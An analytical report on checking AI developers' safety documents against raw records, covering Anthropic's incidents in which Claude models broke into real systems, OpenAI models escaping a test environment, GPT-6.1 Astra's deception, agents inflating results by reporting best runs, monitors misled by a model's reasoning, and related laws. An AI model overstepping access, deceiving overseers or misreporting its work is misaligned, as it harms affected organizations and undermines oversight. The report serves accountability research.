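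Reporting only the best of several runs is much like a drug laboratory testing a sample until it passes. If a method is useless, its scores vary around zero improvement. But the best of ten independent runs will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero if the scores are normally distributed. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine runs will probably think the method works.

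The agents also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye noted that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a program that checked them one sentence at a time might have passed them. Epoch learned about the reruns because it had the transcripts and its researchers examined the results closely.

The experiment covered only one task, in which agents tried to beat a score. That goal may encourage exaggeration more than a routine safety test would. Owen and Bye also could not tell how much of the agents' behavior was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. But a company might create similar pressure to exaggerate if it asks an agent to test a model shortly before a planned release and the agent can infer which result the company wants.

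The problem persists in newer agents. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on the same task by partly recreating the human method, which it had apparently memorized, but did not cite the source of the idea. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models Epoch tried on its everyday tasks met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

In a newsletter, Jack Clark quotes researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who argue that a confident wrong number is worse than honest uncertainty because nobody who uses the number later can tell that it is wrong. A safety document often has several such users, from the engineer who reads the agent's report to the journalist who reads a summary of the published card.

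### Can a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Companies that use AI to draft documents usually plan to have a person check the drafts. None of the three card studies directly tested how well this works, for instance by planting errors in a card and counting how many a reader found. But they offer some clues about how hard checking is.

Checking a card properly takes a lot of work. Toma and colleagues left the factual checks on their generated cards to the jury because confirming the errors would have required specialist knowledge and searching extensively through the files. If researchers studying accuracy could not do this for 48 cards, a developer with a release date to meet is unlikely to do it for every section of a much longer document.

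The low error rate makes checking tedious. If one section in 50 is wrong, a reviewer has to compare dozens of correct sections with their sources to find a single mistake. If one of a card's 34 sections is wrong, a reviewer who checks only five at random has about a 15% chance of finding it. Reading the rest of the card for anything odd would not help much if the error is a plausible dataset size.

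Reviewers may also disagree on what a good card looks like. In the MetaGAI study, two doctoral students scored the same 100 machine-written cards, and the correlation between their scores was 0.44, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly. The first student's scores correlated more strongly with those of two of the language models that scored the cards than with the second student's, but had almost no correlation with those of a third model.

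Using a second model as an editor seemed to help. Both students scored the edited cards higher than the unedited drafts, by about 0.6 to 0.8 points out of 5. The editor could remove unsupported claims because it had the source documents, but it had no more access to unpublished test results than the drafting models did.

People seem to judge AI work better when they already know the subject. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two trials in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers for six days. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. These reviewers had already worked on the same questions long enough to write a paper, so they knew what a real answer would involve. They were in much the same position as the Yale students who wrote their own medical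 notes before reading the AI's. Someone who first learns about a set of safety tests from an AI's summary has much less to compare the summary with.

### Purolea: the requirement nobody looked up

A Michigan drug maker relied on AI-written documents without that kind of knowledge. In an April 2, 2026 warning letter to the company, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the FDA described a three-day inspection in October 2025. Purolea made homeopathic products, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes. The firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how to make each product.

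Nobody had adequately reviewed these documents, and the FDA cited that failure as a separate violation. The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without first doing the process validation that US rules require, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs of the right quality. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had "never told" it.

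The mistake was an omission, as hard to spot as the gaps in AI-written medical notes, and no one at Purolea knew to ask for the missing procedure. Following the ALCOA principles for honest records would not have helped, because there was no validation to record.

The FDA did not object to using AI to draft documents, but it told Purolea that if the firm resumed production, an authorized person in its quality unit, the group that approves procedures and batches, would have to review and clear anything an AI agent produced. The rule is sensible, but it works only if the reviewer knows what the regulations require. Approval from someone who had relied on the same AI agent for that knowledge would add very little. The FDA separately advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation.

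Some of the problems at Purolea did not come from its use of AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the building, and a loading-dock door exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors when it opened. The firm released products without testing them for microbes, relied on suppliers' certificates that it had not properly checked, and did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Given these conditions, its procedures would probably have been poor whoever wrote them.

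The letter's only evidence about the AI's advice also comes from the firm's own account. The agent may never have mentioned validation, or it may have done so in an answer that nobody read. The firm may not have asked a question that would have brought it up. A log of the conversations could settle this, but the FDA did not describe one.

Purolea is therefore weak evidence about large drug makers, which employ specialists who know that validation is compulsory, but better evidence about newcomers. Writing a full set of manufacturing procedures used to require someone who knew at least some of the rules, and that person might have noticed other problems. With an AI agent, a firm can produce the documents without the expertise. A start-up that releases an AI model could do the same with a safety policy or a risk report.

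### Delve: template or evidence?

The accusations against the start-up Delve went further, covering invented evidence as well as poor review. Delve sold software that automates compliance, the work of showing that a company follows security and privacy standards. Two students who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, an anonymous former client writing as "DeepDelver" alleged that the company had generated fake compliance reports. Y Combinator, the start-up program that had backed Delve, dropped it.

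Some of the accusations concerned SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls, often those that protect customers' data. Customers commonly ask for one before trusting a supplier with sensitive information. According to a newsletter from the business magazine Inc., DeepDelver compared allegedly leaked reports and noted that they all used exactly the same language to describe how effective a certain security procedure was.

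Delve disputed much of this in a blog post on March 20, 2026. It said overlap between reports was expected because most compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. It described its templates as "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for reviewing and finalizing their own material. According to AIChief's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve also said that draft templates were not the same as "pre-filled evidence".

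Delve's argument is reasonable for part of a report. Two companies that both require staff to use a second login code can describe that rule in the same words. But an auditor should use each company's own records to judge whether the rule works, so identical wording in those findings is more suspicious, though still not proof of fraud. Auditors often use a stock sentence when they find no problems, so 100 honest audits of well-run companies could all contain the same sentence. To tell these apart from 100 invented audits, someone would need the auditors' working papers, showing which accounts they sampled and when they checked them.

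Delve later offered customers free repeat audits and removed audit firms it considered substandard from its network. Its co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of another TechCrunch article. He was admitting poor quality, not fraud, and the accusations came from an anonymous critic using allegedly leaked documents. The repeat audits could provide much better evidence if auditors with no ties to Delve did them and published how many of the original findings they could confirm.

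## Case studies: AI companies' reports compared with their raw records

The anonymous critic of Delve could only compare the company's reports with one another. To find out whether a safety document is accurate, someone has to compare it with the records behind it, which for an AI developer are mostly transcripts of what its models did. A few such comparisons became public in 2025 and 2026. Most concern Anthropic, largely because it has published detailed accounts of its own failures and let in outside reviewers. Its documents are therefore easier to check than other companies', and the larger number of cases doesn't necessarily mean they are less reliable.

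### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts for similar incidents.

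Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reported three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The company found them in 141,006 test runs. A misconfiguration had connected some of the exercises, which were built by an outside firm, Irregular, to the real internet, although the instructions told the models they had no access. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in the files for up to three months. Once staff started looking, they found all three incidents by the next day. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

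Anthropic initially missed a fourth incident. It wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling files for METR, the independent evaluator. Anthropic disclosed in a much longer assessment that the runs included an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this model repeatedly tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the test setup kept it running until it used up its computing budget.

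The longer assessment also changed much of what the company had said in July.

| Anthropic on July 30 | Anthropic's later assessment |
|---|---|
| There were three incidents, the earliest in April | There were four, the earliest in January |
| The incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | The models showed two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness |
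| The newest model stopped when it realized its target was real | It usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points |
| Safeguards on released models would have blocked the behavior | Some safeguards would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and another only two |

The July explanation relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that it believed this. Researchers later tested the explanation by restarting the model partway through the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual pieces of evidence without the earlier transcript, were much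 more likely to recognize signs of a real system. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had said.

The change in the table's third row shows that even an accurate raw record can mislead. In July, Anthropic cited the newest model's decision to stop as one reason for "cautious optimism", though it said that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The transcript accurately showed the model stopping, but it recorded only one run, and someone had to run the model again to discover that stopping was unusual.

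Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both behaviors, including a business simulation in which Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices after calling it unethical. But Anthropic says the incidents were more severe than anything in those cards, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this serious. Its documents on Opus 4.6 date from February 2026, weeks after the January incident, but could not have mentioned it because nobody had noticed it yet. By the time of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic knew about the incidents and cited them when it raised its risk rating.

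In a September 2 letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked whether the company could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Casar also complained that nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim about safeguards while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. In July, it had said it could not release other transcripts at that point because it had to protect the affected organizations.

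The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found similar behavior in its own tests of Mythos 5 and reported it on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so this rate can't be compared directly with the rate in Anthropic's 141,006 runs. AISI held its own transcripts, so it did not have to wait for Anthropic to search them.

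### What an automated search can miss

No team of people could read all of a large AI developer's transcripts. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million of them, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

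Finding the known incidents is a useful test of the search, like finding planted faults, but four is a small number. A search that randomly misses a fifth of such incidents would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8^4), and one that misses half would find them all about once in 16 attempts. The people who designed the search also knew what these four incidents looked like, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind.

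Staff could test the search by planting 100 realistic but invented incidents and counting how many it found. This would be more informative than reading a random sample of the remaining transcripts, which would not help much with incidents so rare. If staff read 3,000 transcripts and found no incidents, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one, but that would still allow for about 480,000 incidents in 481 million transcripts.

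The reasoning in a transcript can mislead a language model that monitors it. Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on the three original incidents. One new system, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, caught two of them but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was a simulation. A confident explanation can mislead people too, but if a company runs many copies of the same monitor, the same explanation may mislead all of them.

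Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, discussed by thezvi, describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of Claude. Language models first flag suspicious actions, a second stage filters out common false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining alarms a week. In tests, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true ones.

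thezvi considered this probably acceptable if the losses were random. If the filter dropped 70% of true alarms at random, and a model misbehaved ten times, the chance that at least one alarm got through would be about 97% (1 − 0.7^10). But if the filter always dropped alarms about a particular kind of behavior, it could drop all ten. thezvi also objected to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a model that was seriously misbehaving. The company had not noticed the cybersecurity incidents until OpenAI's disclosure led it to look.

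### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February did not take into account that these filters were off for a large group of users. The company disclosed the gap on August 14, in the report's next edition (2026).

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to Claude without these filters and generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Most were contractors, and they talked to Claude and rated its answers to provide training data. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so reviewers received no alarms. Drug laboratories that disabled their audit trails had a similar problem, but Anthropic still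 had the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

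That may well be right, but it depends on how often Sonnet 5 overlooked a dangerous conversation. The company could estimate this from the red-teaming exercises. If it has a list of those in which testers asked for help with biological weapons, it could count how many Sonnet 5 flagged. A search that caught 95% of them would be much more reassuring than one that caught 40%.

In the chemical and biological weapons section of its August report, Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It revised its rating of the risk from its models in February from very low to low. Anthropic separately raised its misalignment rating after the cybersecurity incidents.

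The February report left the contractors' platforms out of its analysis, which was enough to make its rating wrong even if every sentence in it was true. The report would presumably have read the same whether the filters on those platforms were on or off, so it gave readers no evidence about those 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. The August report contains some evidence for this. The company tries to keep its models' private reasoning out of the scoring during training, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. The report says Anthropic had believed it had fixed almost all the leaks of reasoning into scoring, but then found more. It estimates that such leaks affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.2% for Opus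 4.6. In a separate failure, staff misconfigured a filter meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

Some faults were discovered only because an outsider reported them. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work. The unauthorized route had been open for several weeks. The company says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

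### Claude's 24-minute review

The August report includes a review by Mythos 5 of the section on misalignment. Anthropic gave the model access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It began by pointing out the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review an assessment of Claude models. According to The Next Web, it then called the section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms:

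1. One part was more reassuring than the full record supported.
2. The argument relied on a method of keeping data out of training that had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
3. Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the review considered among the most informative about alignment, although it could have published a general description.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway. Disclosing the criticisms was better than hiding them, since readers could take them into account. But a 24-minute review could easily have been done a week earlier, when staff still had time to revise the text.

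The conflict of interest was also worse than the review's opening suggests. Mythos 5 was one of the two models that the section mainly assessed, and the one whose biased reasoning in the cybersecurity incidents most concerned Anthropic. Mythos 5's overall approval is therefore weak evidence that the section was fair. Its specific criticisms are more useful because people with access to the same records can check them, and Anthropic had little reason to print them if they were untrue. The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating, which the rating itself could not show.

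A review like this compares a draft with what staff have recorded. It can catch the omission of something staff discussed in a chat channel, but it is much less likely to reveal a problem that nobody has noticed. If the draft and the review both rely on the same wrong count of incidents, the review will not catch the error.

Anthropic has also used a model at an earlier stage, when test results are produced. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company disclosed that it had used the model to debug its own evaluation tools. Claude now writes a large majority of the company's production code and broken tests need fixing, so there is an ordinary reason to use it this way.

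The main danger is selective debugging, which can happen even if the model isn't trying to cheat. Programmers tend to look for bugs when a result seems wrong and to stop when it seems right. Suppose a scoring program has two faults, one that counts some safe answers as dangerous and another that counts some dangerous answers as safe. Staff who expect a safe model will probably investigate the first fault, because it produces alarming scores. If they ask the model to fix only that one, the final score will make the tested model look safer than it is, even though the fix was correct. To check for this, a reviewer would need a log of every change to the test code, with the scores before and after it. Someone other than the model would also have to decide which results to investigate.

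### METR's outside reviews

METR reviewed five of Anthropic's risk arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. Its access varied widely between reviews.

In the first case, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, partly as practice for obligations it might face later. Two colleagues reviewed it internally. Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

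The next report concerned Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted version of the report, other non-public evidence, and METR's own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version.

In its May 2026 review, METR found inadequate support for the February report's "very low" rating of the risk from automated research. This review also came in two versions, the second of which took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

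Anthropic's August report led to two more reviews: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Date of review | Risk | METR's access | METR's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts and other material | Agreed with the rating of very low |
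| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other non-public evidence | Evidence generally clear, but some parts needed more analysis |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Some non-public material | Conclusion not adequately supported |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report only | Probably low, but the evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |
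| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Internal report and extensive other data | Low, but Anthropic may have crossed its early-warning threshold |

METR often accepted a rating without accepting the argument for it. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because models are still too weak to do much damage, it will rise as they become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

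The October review also compared Anthropic's public report with a fuller version. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The November dispute was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. The company's policy sets an early-warning threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI accelerated it. Anthropic said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15, the last day the report covered. It still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, which is compatible with crossing an early-warning threshold.

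METR's access was best in this last case. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic had given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could veto or redact the October review, but did neither.

METR's better access did not let readers see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table describing the important evidence, including what it was not free to discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but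 they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Even an unredacted report is only a summary. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March, the January incident was already in Anthropic's transcripts, but an expert could have read the whole report, including the redacted passages, without learning about it. In August, Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to hand them over to METR, so METR's involvement was useful whether or not it read them. The later agreement on the cybersecurity incidents gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The investigation was due to last eight weeks, with the option of an extension.

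Anthropic chose METR, much as plants in Gujarat used to choose their auditors. METR's criticisms suggest that it has not become lenient, but readers can't be sure that Anthropic would keep inviting a much harsher reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the company published the report.

### OpenAI and Google

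Outsiders know less about how OpenAI's and Google's documents compare with their records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Google's model cards don't provide this kind of outside scrutiny. But assessing a particular risk at four companies is different from checking a published safety document claim by claim.

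OpenAI's records contained an early warning of its security incident. According to Casar's letter, the company acknowledged in a technical report that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorization in late May. The team's observation did not reach people who recognized its significance. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, about two months later. Unlike at Anthropic, where nobody had looked at the relevant transcripts, somebody at OpenAI saw part of the problem, but the company failed to act on it.

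OpenAI has also changed its plans because of unfavorable test results. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and the model's willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized task and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

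OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is much better evidence of working checks than a paragraph about the importance of safety, because it must have been expensive. A company that treated testing as a formality would probably have reworded the results and released the model. The decision shows that OpenAI's tests could produce an unwelcome result and that someone had the power to act on it, but it doesn't show how many dangers the tests miss. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, and a general description of the results doesn't let outsiders judge how far the model fell short or whether earlier releases came close to failing.

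Anthropic found a bug in the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that rewarded the models for misbehaving as well as for admitting it. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behavior, but the company still restarted the training from a point before the error.

There is less evidence for Google. An outsider would need the safety failures themselves and the reviewers' notes to check the Gemini cards' repeated statement about manual review of those failures. Without these records, readers have Google's conclusion but not the data behind it.

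### Should companies get credit for publishing their faults?

In Anthropic's defense, most of these faults are public only because the company chose to disclose them. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected Anthropic to tell readers about all of them.

Ranking companies by the number of faults they admit can be misleading. Suppose one developer has ten serious faults, finds eight and publishes all eight. Another has 20, finds five and publishes one. Counting disclosures would make the first company look eight times worse, although it has half as many faults and looks harder for them. If critics and customers reward the second company, the first may stop publishing. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean that rivals have better safeguards or that they have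 disclosed less.

But the defense applies only to faults that Anthropic knew about, and it often learned of them because of outsiders. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that found the first three cybersecurity incidents, and METR's investigation led to the fourth. An outside tip exposed the contractors' misuse. Gray Swan, the security firm, noticed the mislabelled test runs in earlier system cards. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these faults, but this record gives little reason to think it would have found them promptly by itself.

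Admitting an error later doesn't make the earlier documents reliable. Anyone who used the February report to decide whether to trust Anthropic's models had to rely on a rating that the company now considers too low. The correction came six months later, when that decision might already have been hard to reverse.

Selective disclosure is harder to judge. Anthropic published embarrassing details in August but completely redacted an incident that its own model rated as highly informative. The company may have had a good reason, such as protecting another organization. A reviewer who knew about the incident could judge whether the reason was sound and whether the published faults were typical of those the company had found.

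Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly to encourage other developers to check for the same gaps. Those developers could search their own records for traffic that had bypassed the filters and publish how much they searched, what they found and how well the search detected planted examples. A company that found no gap could report that and give an outside reviewer the logs to confirm it.

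## Rules and standards meant to make AI documents checkable

Anthropic chose to publish most of the faults in its own documents, which a more secretive developer could have concealed. The European Union and three American states have made some safety documents compulsory for the largest developers. The laws differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company may examine the records behind a document. Researchers have also proposed stricter report formats, tamper-evident logs and several levels of audit, but many of these have not yet been adopted.

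### Europe: reports to a regulator

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Its safety duties apply mainly to models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's threshold is ten times higher, as Chae and colleagues note. Most models on Hugging Face are far smaller, so these duties don't address the blank risk sections in their model cards.

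In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains in more detail how developers can comply with the act. Developers that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply.

The code includes a Model Documentation Form, a template for recording facts such as a model's design, training data, energy use and intended uses. Companies that build products on the model can get some of the entries, and the Commission's AI Office can request the others. The public has no right to see the form. Signatories agree to protect the information from unintended changes and to keep it for ten years after the model's release.

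For the most powerful models, the code also requires a safety report, which the developer sends to the AI Office. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but they are too few to check a score. If 5% of a model's answers were dangerous, five random samples would include no dangerous answer 77% of the time (0.95^5). With 100 samples, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The developer also draws the samples itself, so the office has to trust that they are random.

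Under the code, qualified outsiders should test these models too, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find suitable evaluators. The act itself lets the Commission demand documents and, if they leave questions open, test the model or appoint experts to do so. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026. A company that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those of the American states, but four months is too short to know how often the Commission will use them.

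### California: published summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

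A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Seven of the entries are basic facts that software could fill in, such as the release date, the supported languages and the developer's web address. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can contain all of this, so a company that already publishes a detailed one may have little to add.

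SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect test transcripts or run their own tests. A developer that redacts passages from a published document must keep them for five years, but unlike the FDA's rules for drug laboratories, the law doesn't require it to keep the raw records behind the document. A developer could apparently comply by truthfully stating that no outside evaluator took part, unless its own framework had promised one.

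According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them.

The framework has some force because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published rules. But the developer writes those rules, so the law may encourage vague promises. A developer that promises two outside tests and skips the second is in violation, but it would be very hard to prove that it had broken a promise to "seek outside input where appropriate."

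Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. That deadline would not have helped with Anthropic's January incident, because nobody discovered it until August. Most categories in the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count.

SB 53's protection for employees may be the best way it gives investigators to get the raw records. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of these incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, if they have reasonable cause. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee who knew that a company had left out a failed test could tell an investigator which file to ask for, much as Dinesh Thakur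 did at Ranbaxy. These protections can't help with failures that no employee has noticed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the text, requires nearly the same framework and transparency report as California does. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it occurred, a shorter deadline than California's.

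The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office naming their owners and contacts, and must pay its running costs. The act doesn't order the office to inspect test records or run tests. But the office has broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so its rules could matter more than the act's list of documents.

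Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that this requirement starts on January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has one like it. A good compliance audit could reveal that a company skipped tests it had promised, but it might miss that the tests were too easy, since a company can fully comply with a weak framework. The developer also hires the auditor, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

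| | Required documents | Outside access to raw records | Independent check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Documentation form and safety report, mostly for the regulator | Test samples, and more on request | Outside tests expected, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Public framework and transparency report | No routine access | None required | $1 million per violation |
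| New York, from 2027 | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | None in the act, but the new office can make rules | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Safety and transparency disclosures | Depends on the auditor's access | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Supporters of these laws regard them as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while letting government bodies verify the companies' claims. It adds that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Judging by its text, the law provides far less for verification than it leaves to trust in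 the companies.

### When a statement is false

California and New York both ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption would probably have protected Anthropic's February risk report, which was wrong because staff didn't know that the filters on the contractors' platforms were off. A prosecutor could still argue that a reasonable company would have checked the filters.

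The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and much less for the leading developers. The state's legislators had lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

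Penalties for false statements may also make companies say less. One objection raised in an online discussion of the law, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, was that a company's safest way to avoid a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is to say nothing about it. Large developers must still publish the required summaries, but they could drop voluntary details, such as the lists of blind spots and internal disagreements that made some of Anthropic's reports useful.

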